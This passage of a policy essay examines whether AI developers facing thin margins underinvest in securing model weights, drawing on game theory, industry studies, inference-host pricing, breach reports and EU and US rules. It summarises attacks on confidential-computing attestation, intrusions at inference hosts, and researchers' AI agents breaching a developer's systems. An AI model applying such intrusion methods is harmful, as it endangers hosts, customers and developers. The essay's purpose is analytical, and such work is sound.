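| A pays for security | 800, 800 | 350, 1,150 |
| A skimps | 1,150, 350 | 700, 700 |

Each firm makes $350 million more by skimping on security, whatever the other does. So both skimp and make $700 million, although they would have made $800 million if both had paid for it. External harm, which the table leaves out, makes the outcome worse still.

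Askell and colleagues use this kind of game to analyse when AI companies will develop their systems responsibly. In their version, a company should cooperate if

*p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b* > *p* × *c* + (1 − *p*) × *d*

Here *p* is a company's confidence that the other company will pay for security. The company's profit is *a* if both pay, *b* if it alone pays, *c* if it alone skimps and *d* if both skimp. In the table, *c* is greater than *a* and *d* is greater than *b*, so the company earns more by skimping whatever the value of *p*.

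Trust between the companies would start to matter if customers punished one that skimped on security while its rival paid for it. Suppose this cost the skimping company $400 million, reducing *c* from 1,150 to 750. Each company would then rather pay if it were more than 87.5% confident that the other would too. If $250 million of the skimping company's lost profit went to the company that paid, *b* would rise from 350 to 600, and 67% confidence would be enough.

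Askell and colleagues also expect cooperation to be easier when companies deal with each other repeatedly, because a company that cheats today can expect retaliation tomorrow. They expect it to be harder when rivals are closely matched, because saving a little time or money can then put one ahead. But a company can retaliate only if it detects the cheating, and it cannot see how well a rival guards its weights. It might discover that a competitor had been skimping on security only after a theft, and perhaps not even then.

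Price competition gives companies more reason to skimp on security because it increases the $300 million gain from undercutting. If customers never switched, each company would gain $50 million by skimping, the $200 million saved minus $150 million in expected losses. Both companies would then pay for security if those expected losses rose modestly.

In practice, however, firms may gain little by spending less on security. A developer with well-tuned software loses only a few percent of its output to confidential computing, so a rival that left the protection off could cut its prices by only a few percent, and few customers would switch for that. Companies probably gain more by releasing models sooner. Askell and colleagues are mainly concerned with the race to release first, and they acknowledge that the problem would be milder if being first brought little advantage.

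One company's security also does less for the public when its rival skimps on security. If two developers have equally dangerous models and each faces a separate 10% chance of theft, the chance that thieves get at least one model is 19%. If one developer reduces its own risk to 1%, that chance falls only to about 11%. If both do, it falls to 2%. The benefit of one company acting alone may be even smaller, because a thief who finds one target too difficult can try the other.

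Lentso (2025) extended Gordon and Loeb's model to two connected firms and found that when the firms' risks added together, each tended to rely on the other's security and spend too little on its own. Letting the firms learn from experience slowed their drift towards low spending but did not prevent it.

### Companies with a lead and money in the bank

The leading developers have strong reasons to protect their weights even if token prices keep falling. Investors value these companies mainly for the profits they expect in later years, so the loss from a theft depends little on the current quarter's margin. If a company is worth $1 trillion, a theft that reduces its value by 1% costs its shareholders $10 billion.

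Low token prices can even make the newest model more valuable to a closed-weight developer, because the developer then depends more on its lead over competitors. A competitor that obtained the newest weights could eliminate the profit from that lead.

But how much the developer loses depends on who steals the model and when. A commercial rival could sell access to it or use it to catch up. An intelligence agency that used the model for cyberattacks would not take customers, so the developer might lose little beyond its reputation, and not even that if nobody discovered the theft. The developer's lead over its rivals is also short, which limits the sales it can lose to any one theft.

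The case for relying on a company's own interest is weaker at the highest security levels. SL4 and SL5 defend against states, and theft by a state may cause the most harm to others but the smallest loss to the developer. A developer has stronger commercial reasons to stop a rival's spy or a disloyal employee, which is the purpose of SL3.

Large cash reserves are a stronger reason to doubt that tight cash would limit security spending. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic had raised $141 billion by the time it filed to go public and still had $131 billion of it. The $368 million from the earlier example is less than 0.3% of the remaining money, and the rough figure of $3 billion a year for SL5 facilities is about 2.3%. Anthropic could pay for strong security through several quarters of operating losses, although the money also has to back its enormous computing commitments.

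Having money does not give a company a reason to spend it on security. Mowshowitz also reports that Anthropic would accept outside evaluators working inside the company but would not "pace the frontier", or slow the development of more powerful models, unless the whole industry did the same. A company with $131 billion in the bank can afford to slow down for a while, so it is more likely to be worried about falling behind, as in the two-company game, than about money.

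Reserves also depend on margins in the long run. Investors supply the money because they expect large profits later, and would supply less if cheap models made those profits look unlikely. A leading developer could fund itself from its reserves for years after that, but a smaller one that has to raise money every year would be affected almost at once.

### What happened in other industries

Airlines provide the best evidence that profits affect spending on safety. *Profitability and Product Quality* (Rose, 1990) compared accidents at 35 large US passenger airlines from 1957 to 1986 with each airline's operating margin in the previous year. Rose used the previous year's margin because an accident reduces profits in the year it happens. The study also controlled for flight length, the airline's experience, foreign and Alaskan routes, and changes in technology and regulation that affected all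 airlines.

An airline margin 7.6 percentage points higher was associated with 7.4% fewer accidents, or 3.17 accidents per million departures instead of 3.42 at the accident rate of the early 1980s. This estimate falls just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. The effect was larger and more precise when Rose compared each airline only with its own record in other years. It is therefore unlikely that the pattern arises because better-managed airlines are both more profitable and safer.

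The effect was strongest among the smaller airlines. For them, the same rise in margin implies 14% to 19% fewer accidents, while the largest airlines showed no clear effect. The accident data alone are too sparse to prove that size made a difference. But Rose found a similar pattern, with a statistically clear difference by size, in reports of lesser incidents at 26 airlines from 1981 to 1986. For small airlines, each extra percentage point of margin went with 4% to 8% fewer reported incidents. Large airlines reported more incidents when they were more profitable, which may reflect their reporting practices more than their safety.

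Rose suggests two explanations for the difference between large and small airlines. Large airlines may find it easier to raise money, or the Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates US airlines, may watch them more closely. If access to money kept large airlines safe, a rich AI developer like Anthropic resembles them, but size protects a developer much less if the reason was close inspection, because money can't replace an inspector.

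According to Brigham Young University, a later study by Madsen of 133 US airlines from 1990 to 2007 found that airlines were safest when their profits were either far above or far below their goals. Every 10% of distance from the goal, in either direction, was associated with a 7% lower likelihood of an accident. Airlines close to their goals were the riskiest, perhaps because a small cut in safety spending could determine whether they met them. If AI companies behave the same way, a developer about to narrowly miss a quarterly forecast may be more tempted to delay a security project than one losing billions.

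Banking offers evidence on whether firms take more risks when they expect lower future profits. *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking* (Keeley, 1990) studied the charter value of American banks, which is roughly what the right to operate as a bank is worth in future profits. It found that as competition reduced this value, banks bought riskier assets and held less capital to absorb losses. Later studies of the link between charter value and risk have had mixed results.

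Suppose a gamble would add $5 million to a bank's profit but has a 10% chance of ruining it. If the bank's future profits are worth $100 million, the gamble's expected cost is $10 million, so the owners should refuse. If competition reduces those future profits to $30 million, the expected cost falls to $3 million, and they should accept. The bank's customers have little reason to object, because deposit insurance pays them if the gamble fails.

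AI developers are in a similar position when the public would suffer most of the damage from a theft. But a bank can quickly make its balance sheet riskier and earn more immediately, while a developer that dismantles its security saves relatively little and may expose its main asset. I therefore expect weaker effects in AI than in banking, at least at companies whose models still earn a large premium.

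Nuclear power seems to be a counterexample. In *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, Hausman (2014) studied US electricity deregulation, during which utilities with regulated prices sold about half of the country's commercial reactors to independent companies. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would neglect safety to save money. Hausman compared changes in safety at the reactors that were sold with changes at those that were not, and found that safety improved after the sales.

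Hausman (2014) reports that the sold plants had fewer fires, fewer unplanned power changes and fewer serious enforcement actions, and that their workers received less radiation. The size of the improvement is uncertain because such events are rare. The plants also produced more electricity, so the improvement did not come from running them less.

The new owners faced competition, but their margins were wide. Nuclear plants cost far less to run than the fossil-fuel plants they competed with, so each day of operation was very profitable, and a safety problem that shut a plant down was very expensive. The study is therefore good evidence that competition alone need not reduce safety, but much weaker evidence about thin margins. Hausman warns that the result might not hold for a plant about to close, because its owner has few future profits to protect.

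Two other differences limit the comparison with AI. Hausman's explanation depends on a strong regulator that can shut an unsafe plant. A reactor with a serious fault also stops earning money, whereas a developer can keep selling tokens after its weights are copied.

Hospitals offer a closer parallel because the harm comes from stolen or exposed information. Gaynor, Hydari and Telang (2012), in *Is Patient Data Better Protected in Competitive Healthcare Markets?*, compared about 200 data breaches at US hospitals between 2006 and 2011 with the amount of competition in some 380 local areas. Areas with more competition had more breaches. Going from five equally sized hospitals to four was associated with roughly 25% fewer breaches, after adjusting for population, income, the number of hospital beds and breach-reporting laws.

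Gaynor and colleagues suggest that hospitals under competitive pressure move money from data protection, which patients cannot see, to things patients can see. Weight security is at least as hard for a customer to see. But the study compared different places instead of following the same hospitals as competition changed, so some other difference between the places could explain the result. It also did not measure margins or security budgets. A hospital in a crowded market might neglect data protection even with a healthy margin, because it would rather spend the money on attracting patients.

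Together, the airline and bank studies support the fourth premise for companies with little cash or little future profit to protect. They give much less reason to expect security cuts at a developer with a valuable lead and a large cash reserve. The hospital study raises a different concern, that competition may lead such a developer to shift money and attention towards whatever customers notice.

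### Evidence from AI companies

Whether any AI developer has cut security, or put off improving it, because token revenue fell short remains an open question. Such a case would be direct evidence for the premise, but none of the studies above examined AI developers, and the quarterly figures for revenue, computing and operating profit do not show what a company spends on protecting its weights. A company that had made such a cut would have good reason to keep it quiet, since announcing it would alarm customers and help thieves.

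The closest evidence concerns competition and time rather than margins. Anthropic turned some of its own security commitments into industry-wide recommendations, which is consistent with the two-company game, but it did not attribute the change to falling token prices, and it had ample cash. Associated Press' *Risks Spelled Out for Anthropic Investors Include Possible Harms From Runaway AI* (2026) reports another warning to investors, that Anthropic's models might develop too quickly for the company to put adequate safety measures in place. More money would reduce that risk only if it could speed up security work.

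A proper test would resemble Rose's study of airlines. Researchers would need several years of data on each developer's margins, security staff, security controls and the results of outside attempts to break in. They could then check whether a developer's security weakened in the year after its margin fell, and whether it weakened more at companies with small reserves. The price cuts of 2026 would be a natural place to start because they put more pressure on some developers than on others.

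## Whether customers pay for confidentiality

The argument's fifth premise is that neither customers nor regulators make up the shortfall when a seller's margin no longer pays for security. The reason given for customers is that they lose little when a model's weights are stolen. If thieves take a law firm's prompts, the firm may lose clients and face lawsuits, but if they take the weights of the model it uses, the firm can go on using the same model the next day. The firm should therefore be willing to pay to protect its data but almost nothing to protect the weights.

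Suppose the firm buys two billion tokens a year at $10 per million, for a bill of $20,000. A leak of its prompts would cost it $5 million, and protected serving would cut the yearly chance of a leak from 1% to 0.5%. That protection is worth $25,000 a year to the firm, more than it spends on tokens. A retailer with the same bill might lose only $100,000 from a leak of routine customer emails, so the same protection is worth $500 a year to it, or 2.5% of its bill.

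Stolen weights could hurt the law firm a little, because thieves could study them for ways to trick the firm's own AI tools. But when a seller improves the security of its weights, it protects every customer, including those that paid nothing extra, so each customer can leave the expense to the others.

Two kinds of customer have more to lose from a theft. One is a company that has fine-tuned a model, meaning trained it further on its own data. Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that such a company may count as the model's owner. A bank that fine-tunes a model on its fraud records has good reason to keep the result secret, and Chutes, a hosting company, rents dedicated GPUs with confidential computing for this purpose. But the bank mainly needs to protect its own additions, which are the only secret if it started from an open-weight model. If it started from a closed-weight model, its spending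 on confidentiality may also help protect the original weights, though only on the machines that serve the bank.

A government that fears a rival state will obtain the model could lose a great deal, and it can afford to pay for a guarded facility to run its own copy. But the same weights are also on the seller's commercial machines, and a spy needs only one copy. The government would have to pay the seller to secure every copy, or make that a condition of doing business.

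### What hosts charge for protected serving

Ordinary hosts and hosts with protected hardware sell the same open-weight models, so comparing their prices is a fairly clean test of what buyers will pay to protect their data. The table compares posted prices at Parasail, an ordinary host, and at two protected hosts, Phala and NEAR AI. The NEAR AI prices come from a test copy of its website, *Confidential Inference Cloud*, so its live prices may differ. Prices are in dollars per million input and output tokens, and the last column assumes three input tokens for every output token, with nothing cached.

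| Model | Ordinary price at Parasail | Protected price | Premium for protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.22 / 0.50 | 2.00 / 2.00 (Phala) | 590% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.14 / 0.28 | 0.30 / 0.50 (NEAR AI) | 100% |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 0.15 / 1.00 | 0.17 / 1.10 (NEAR AI) | 11% |
| GLM 5.2 | 1.40 / 4.40 | 1.40 / 4.40 (NEAR AI) | 0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.10 / 0.75 | 0.15 / 0.60 (Phala) | 0% |
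| Gemma 4 31B | 0.15 / 0.40 | 0.13 / 0.40 (NEAR AI) | −7% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.04 / 0.20 | 0.04 / 0.15 (Phala) | −16% |
| GLM 5.2 | 1.40 / 4.40 | 1.26 / 3.00 (Phala) | −21% |
| GLM 5.1 | 1.40 / 4.40 | 0.85 / 3.30 (NEAR AI) | −32% |

The median premium is zero. Four of the nine protected prices are lower than Parasail's, and the two large premiums are for an old Llama model and a very cheap DeepSeek model. Hosts' prices also differ for reasons unrelated to protection. The two protected hosts' prices for GLM 5.2 differ by 21%, and Parasail charges 5% more for gpt-oss-120b than another ordinary host, according to DigitalOcean's *Inference Pricing*.

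The comparison could be different for the coding agent described earlier, because most of its input is cached. GLM 5.2 would cost an average of 40 cents per million tokens for that agent at Parasail and 34 cents at Phala. NEAR AI doesn't list a price for cached input. If it gives no discount, the average there would be $1.43.

List prices for whole machines don't show a clear premium either. One small GPU cloud has advertised protected H200s at $3.60 an hour and unprotected ones at $4.07, although one vendor's prices are weak evidence about the market.

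Buyers may value protection even if they pay no premium for it. In a competitive market the price follows the seller's cost, and confidential computing may reduce a well-run host's output by only a few percent. Protected hosts may also be selling below cost to attract customers.

Traffic helps to separate these explanations. If buyers valued protection and could get it at no extra charge, many should choose the hosts that offer it. Miller (2026), in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*, estimates that hosts with protected hardware carry 0.5% or less of the roughly 25 trillion tokens that pass through OpenRouter each day, or at most 125 billion tokens. Even at the 41 cents per million tokens that OpenRouter users were paying in early November, all the protected hosts together would earn less than $19 million a year from that traffic.

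Most OpenRouter customers evidently care more about other things, such as speed or the choice of models, than about confidentiality. But OpenRouter is a poor place to look for hospitals and banks, which are more likely to negotiate a contract directly with a cloud company or a developer. The consultancy Creative Strategies argues in *Confidential AI* that price premiums will bring in less money than regulated work that companies could not otherwise have approved at any price. If so, customers pay for protection by buying tokens they would not have bought without it, which a comparison of prices cannot detect.

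### Privacy included in the product

Apple, Google and Meta all offer private inference without a separate charge. Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in 2024 for requests too demanding for an iPhone or Mac. Apple promises that the servers use a customer's data only to answer the request and keep none of it afterwards, and that Apple's staff cannot read it. It publishes the server software so outside researchers can check these promises.

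Google makes a similar promise for some Gemini features on Pixel phones with Private AI Compute, which followed in 2025 and runs on Google's own chips. Meta's Private Processing gives WhatsApp users AI summaries of their messages without letting Meta read them. According to sysdesign-wiki, a collection of notes on engineering designs, Meta combines protected hardware with attestation, a public log of the software and anonymous credentials, which let users prove they are entitled to use the service without giving their names.

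Apple's and Google's customers pay for this privacy in the price of a phone or computer, while Meta funds it mainly from advertising revenue. None of these companies sells a cheaper, less private version of the same feature, so it is impossible to tell from their products how much users would pay for the privacy. But a company may bear the cost to protect something else it sells. WhatsApp, for example, promises users that Meta cannot read their messages, and summarizing those messages on an ordinary server would break that promise.

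### What buyers say and what they do

In Cisco's *2024 Data Privacy Benchmark Study*, 68% of the privacy and security professionals surveyed were concerned that generative AI could disclose information to the public or to competitors, yet 48% admitted entering non-public company information into such tools. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, cites a 2025 survey in which 40% of the files that employees uploaded to AI tools contained personal or payment-card data. Some of the employers must have had contracts that allowed these uploads, so not all of the employees were careless.

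Customers reacted much more strongly when a seller openly took privacy away. In June 2026 Anthropic began keeping all chats with its most powerful models, Fable and Mythos, for 30 days. Forlini (2026), in *While OpenAI and Anthropic battle over data privacy*, quotes an adviser to businesses who said many companies had an "almost allergic reaction". Customers whose contracts promised zero data retention, under which the seller does not keep prompts and answers, had to give up that protection to use the new models. Many declined to use Fable 5. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs AI benchmarks, declined to run its verified tests on the model because that would have exposed its private questions.

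In August OpenAI responded by advertising that it still offered zero retention to business customers. The two largest sellers were now competing on privacy. How many customers Anthropic lost over the rule is hard to judge, because Fable 5's high price also put businesses off.

The buyers in this dispute wanted a promise in a contract, and most did not ask for hardware that would prove the seller had kept it. A promise costs a seller much less than protected servers. Some companies want more certainty and are considering running open-weight models on machines they control. Forlini notes that this takes more technical skill and may mean accepting a weaker model. Switching to open-weight models also takes revenue away from the companies that have secret weights to guard.

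### Why buyers cannot judge security

*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) explains how good products can disappear from a market when buyers cannot recognise them. Its example is used cars, but the reasoning also applies to hosts. Suppose a careful host spends $1.15 to serve a million tokens and a careless one spends $1.00. Buyers would pay $1.20 for careful serving and $1.00 for careless serving. If half the hosts are careful and nobody can tell which, a buyer will pay only the average value, $1.10. At that price careful hosts lose money, so they leave or become careless. Buyers then expect carelessness and pay $1.00, so nobody sells careful serving even though buyers value it at five cents more than it costs.

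An experiment in 2026 showed how little buyers knew. *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) describes how researchers at the security company Dragos sent AI services two million prompts, each containing a decoy. The decoys included fake Amazon login keys tied to an empty account (*Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter*, 2026). Nobody had a legitimate reason to use those keys, so the researchers could tell from each login attempt which prompt somebody had read.

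Cornelißen (2026), in *Dragos*, reports break-ins at three or more hosts, the earliest in mid-July. None of the three knew until Dragos told them. Middlemen had also read prompts and passed them to companies that should never have received them, even when the customer had requested zero retention. Sellers in Akerlof's market know which cars are bad, but some of these sellers did not know they had been breached, so even an honest host could not have reliably told its customers whether their prompts were confidential.

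Attestation could fix part of this problem, because it lets a customer check the host's software before sending a prompt. *OpenPcc* reports that its prototype can spread the main overhead of attestation over many requests, adding a few milliseconds to each. The prototype also lets users rely on parties they can verify independently instead of trusting one company that controls the entire system.

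But a customer, or someone acting for the customer, has to run the check and understand the result. Phala, which sells only protected serving, was one of the breached hosts. Miller reports that its server was running in a bypass mode meant for developers, and that the intruder got in through a monitoring dashboard outside the protected area. Miller thinks the hardware would have stopped the attack if Phala had used it properly.

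At NEAR AI, the weakness was a flaw in SGLang, which ran inside the protected area. An intruder exploited it in early November and, according to NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026), could have observed customers' requests on one server, including those in confidential mode. Attestation would not have revealed the flaw, because the server was running exactly the software that NEAR AI had published.

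Somebody therefore has to inspect the software too. Miller knows of only one professional audit, from 2025, of the code on which Phala and NEAR AI build their services, and of no private-inference host that pays outsiders to find flaws in it. Volunteers do much of the inspection. In August one group noticed that NEAR AI's SGLang controls required no password, but it missed the two other flaws that made the break-in possible. Four volunteer reviews, including one by Miller, missed a weakness in the encryption at Venice, which resells protected models.

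The hardware and the attestation process also have flaws. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) describes an attack in which someone who controls a server inserts a device between the processor and its memory and feeds the processor old encrypted data. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that attackers can redirect a customer's connection from a genuine protected server to a compromised one. Researchers tried seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented this. The flaw affects Meta's Private Processing.

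These problems make attestation less reliable, but a buyer who uses it still knows more than one who has only a contract. The buyer learns much less from it about whether the model weights are secure. A report from the server that answers a request doesn't cover the copies of the weights on backup drives or research machines, or show which employees can reach them. A customer also cannot repeat the Dragos experiment on weights, because customers cannot plant a decoy in them.

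### Whether breaches are punished

Buyers who cannot judge a company's security in advance might still encourage it by leaving after a breach. But breaches have usually cost companies little. In *Examining the Costs and Causes of Cyber Incidents* (2016), Romanosky studied more than 12,000 incidents and found that a typical one cost the company less than $200,000, or about 0.4% of its annual revenue. A few cost far more.

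At Anthropic's third-quarter rate of revenue, 0.4% of a year's sales is about $270 million. If the yearly chance of losing that much were 10%, Gordon and Loeb's rule would justify spending at most about $10 million a year on extra security. A theft of weights that let a rival catch up could cost Anthropic much more than a typical breach. But if customers reacted to the theft as they have to typical breaches, their reaction would give the company little reason to pay for SL4.

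The Dragos findings led to a harsher penalty for some hosts. OpenRouter removed three hosts, notified affected customers and withdrew 125 endpoints from its zero-retention list, according to its *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026). An endpoint is one model at one host, and OpenRouter withdrew some of the 125 only as a precaution. It did not name the three hosts, but Miller believes that Phala was among them. OpenRouter had been sending Phala 40 to 75 billion tokens a day, most of Phala's traffic, and sent none after 11 November.

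Few customers could have punished Phala so quickly on their own. OpenRouter could because it chooses among more than a hundred hosts, many of which sell the same models, and because Dragos had given it evidence. OpenRouter cannot replace a closed-weight model such as Claude with an identical model from another company, and an outside researcher would have trouble proving that someone had copied its weights. OpenRouter also did not penalize every host that had a leak. Together and Novita both published notices about their own incidents, and neither is on Miller's list of the three.

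Anthropic's experience in the autumn of 2026 was milder. eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems* (2026) reported in October that researchers at the startup Cathedral had used AI agents to enter Anthropic's business systems in under 12 hours. Anthropic confirmed that the intrusion had exposed some customers' contact and account details. The Associated Press reported that in November Anthropic sold about $81 billion of shares in the largest initial public offering on record, and that the price rose 17% on the first day.

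The intrusion clearly did not deter investors, but one case is weak evidence of how they or customers would react to a theft of weights. The researchers took no weights, source code or conversations, so the company's main asset was intact. The shares might have sold for more without the intrusion. Investors also had larger matters to consider, including the operating loss that Anthropic reported between the two events.

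### When protection for data also protects weights

Even if customers pay only to protect their own data, their money could help protect model weights, because the same hardware can protect both. An essay on LessWrong, *private ai clouds are the future of inference*, argues that if a developer decrypts its weights only inside protected machines, anyone trying to steal them has to break the same defences that guard users' queries. The essay gives a 70% chance that both OpenAI and Anthropic will launch private inference services by mid-2027. According to Miller, OpenAI said in November 2026 that it was testing private inference.

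The hypothetical seller from earlier spends 20 cents per million tokens on the running cost of protected hardware and $1 on fixed security, such as guards and staff. If customers who want privacy pay for the hardware, the seller saves the 20 cents, a sixth of its security bill, but still has to fund the other $1.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe a design that protects both model weights and customer prompts, and much of it serves both purposes. One small program decrypts the weights and the prompt in protected memory, and attestation lets the developer and the customer each check the program first. Both need to know that it only runs the model, so both benefit if outsiders can inspect its code and rebuild it to confirm that the published code is what runs.

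The designs differ in whom they must keep out. Customer privacy requires excluding the developer, while protecting the weights requires excluding the owner of the machines. At SL4 and above, the developer may also have to exclude its own staff, starting from the first stage of training. A developer can therefore protect its weights and still read every prompt. In one version of the design, the service provider decrypts the prompt outside the protected area and then passes it in, which makes the weights no less safe but gives the customer no privacy from the provider.

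Control of the keys also differs. The easiest option is to keep the key to the weights in the cloud company's key service, but a thief who took over the developer's administrator account there could change the access rules and decrypt the weights. For SL4 and SL5, RAND's scale requires the keys to stay inside the protected hardware, which is harder to build. Customers whose prompts are encrypted separately gain nothing from that extra work, so they have no reason to pay for it.

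Limits on outgoing data are another measure that protects only the weights. They would not stop a thief from copying a short file such as a confidential contract, so a service built purely for privacy doesn't need them. If the intruder at NEAR AI had found a secret model on that server, the hardware would not have protected the weights, because the intruder was already running code beside them. A limit on outgoing data might have been the only remaining obstacle.

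Promising customers privacy can even make weights harder to protect. Pattern Labs and Anthropic list attempts to reconstruct a model from its answers as a threat to the model's confidentiality. A developer can detect suspicious patterns by reading customers' prompts. If it has promised not to read them, it has to run those checks inside the protected area or rely on cruder signs, such as the number of requests from each account.

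## What laws and government buyers require and reward

The second half of the fifth premise is that regulators do not make up the shortfall either. Five sets of rules and promises are relevant as of December 2026, but only the European Union's AI Act directly requires developers to secure their weights. California requires developers to publish a plan that covers weight security, and New York and Illinois will require safety plans from January 2027. Six American companies have also made voluntary promises to the White House. None of the five is mainly about keeping customers' prompts private, which privacy laws and contracts cover.

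| Measure | Who has to follow it | What it requires | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models in the EU | Adequate security; for those who sign the Code, against at least skilled criminals and insiders | The European Commission's AI Office |
| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | A published plan that describes how the developer secures its weights | The state Attorney General |
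| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | A published safety plan | The state Attorney General and a new oversight office |
| Illinois's SB 315, from January 2027 | Large frontier developers | A published safety plan | Independent auditors, every year from 2028 |
| White House Accord | Six companies, voluntarily | Internal controls, mainly on what models can do | Auditors that the companies hire |

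### The European duty

The AI Act requires the provider of a general-purpose model with "systemic risk" to ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. The Act presumes that a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The experts who led drafting of the Code of Practice's security chapter assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have to comply. In a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warned that hundreds of models could pass the threshold within a few years.

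The Act does not define "adequate". The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) provides a standard for companies that choose to sign it. A company that doesn't sign must still obey the Act, but has to show in some other way that its security is adequate.

Each signatory states in a "Security Goal" which attackers it intends to withstand. These must include insiders and an outside group comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million, with major attack infrastructure but no existing access to the company. RAND describes the attackers at SL3 in almost the same terms. Signatories must add any other attackers they expect, which could include states, but each company makes that judgement itself.

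The Code's budget of €1 million is small for such a valuable target. RAND put the cost of training GPT-4 at $78 million, so a thief with a one-in-ten chance of getting a similar model could spend several times €1 million and still expect to profit.

The Code also lists measures for protecting unpublished weights. A signatory keeps a register of every device and place that stores the weights, encrypts them in storage and in transit, and decrypts them only into temporary memory. It limits how fast data can leave software with access to the weights, and it checks the backgrounds of staff who might get access. A signatory may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective.

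The more expensive items come with qualifications. Signatories use confidential computing "as appropriate", which the Code defines as suitable and necessary for the purpose. A company that plans to defend only against criminals and insiders could argue that a cheaper way of protecting weights in use is enough. Regular security reviews by outsiders apply only to companies whose own expertise is inadequate, and a large developer will probably say that its expertise is adequate.

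The security commitment exempts any model that is less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download. Competition from open-weight models therefore removes the duty to secure a model at roughly the same point as it removes the price premium that would pay for that security. A company that stores its small and large models on the same machines gains little from the exemption, since it has to protect those machines anyway.

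The main check is a report that the company gives the AI Office, normally by the time a model goes on sale. It states the Security Goal, lists every security measure and explains how the measures meet the goal, including how far they follow guidance such as RAND's. For its most capable models, the company generally updates the report at least every six months. The AI Office receives much more detail than the public, but it needs staff who can assess that detail. In 2025 the drafting chairs supported expanding the office's AI safety unit to 100 staff and the whole team implementing the Act to 200.

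Two other commitments directly affect security spending. A signatory's board must oversee whether the people responsible for managing risk have enough staff, computing and funds. And a company that finds the risk from theft unacceptable must fix its security before going ahead, and keep the model off the market if necessary. A manager who wants to cut the security budget would have to defend the cut both to the board and when the company decides whether the risk from theft is acceptable.

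The Commission has been able to enforce the Act since 2 August 2026. According to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026), it can evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to "write, implement, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework (California Legislature, 2025). According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), the framework must describe, among other things, how the company protects unreleased weights from unauthorised transfer or modification by insiders and outsiders. The company must update the framework at least once a year.

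SB 53 sets no security level, so a developer could comply by describing SL2 measures and carrying them out. ARI, an advocacy group that favours stronger regulation, argues in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that agencies should have the power to set formal standards and hold companies to them. SB 53 also penalises a company that breaks its own framework, which gives cautious companies a reason to promise less. When Anthropic turned some of its commitments into recommendations for the whole industry, it reduced what it could be accused of breaking, whatever its reason for the change.

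Outsiders may learn little from the published plan. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that developers can redact it to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity and national security. Some redaction is sensible, because details of a company's defences would help a thief. But it leaves customers and researchers unable to tell whether a well-written plan describes a strong security programme or a weak one.

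The law firm Morrison Foerster (2025) notes that the state Attorney General enforces the law. The legislation tracker BillTrack50 lists a maximum civil penalty of $1 million. Developers must also report critical safety incidents, but the law counts a theft of weights as one only if it results in death or injury, so secretly copying a model would not by itself meet that part of the definition.

New York's RAISE Act began as a tougher bill. The version that ARI described required developers to have reasonable cybersecurity protections and barred them from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. After negotiations with the governor, legislators moved the law closer to California's. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that the amendment adopted California's $500 million revenue threshold and cut the maximum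 fines by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The final law also omits the outside audits included in earlier drafts, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*.

New York still goes further than California in some respects. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in most cases under SB 53. JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* lists the compromise or release of model weights as a cause of reportable harm, and adds that the Attorney General can seek a court order as well as a fine. An office within the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee the law, as National Law Review reports, and large developers will pay for the oversight. An office with its own budget is more likely to notice a weak plan than a prosecutor with many other duties.

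Illinois was the first state to require independent audits of large AI developers. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the audits will be required every year from 2028. If the auditors examine how a company actually guards its weights, misrepresenting those protections will become much riskier. But auditors who check only whether a company followed its own plan can't tell whether the plan was strong enough.

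The revenue thresholds leave out developers that may need the rules most. Small companies with little cash are the most likely to cut security when margins shrink, and a company with $400 million in revenue does not have to publish a framework in California or New York. California's legislators acknowledged in SB 53 that models from smaller companies may one day pose catastrophic risks and that new legislation may then be necessary. The Trump administration also wants a single federal law in place of differing state laws, and such a law could displace all three.

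### The White House Accord

President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and NVIDIA signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of protection. A company sets controls on its models, an internal team checks that the controls work, an outside auditor or evaluator assesses them, and a committee of independent directors oversees everyone.

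The controls concern what models can do, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and whether they break into systems by themselves. The aims Mascellino describes do not include protecting weights from human thieves, although a company could include this in its own standards. Amazon has not signed, even though it owns some of the machines that run Anthropic's models.

The accord had no deadlines at first. The companies have since agreed to form their internal teams, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. But the pledges remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*).

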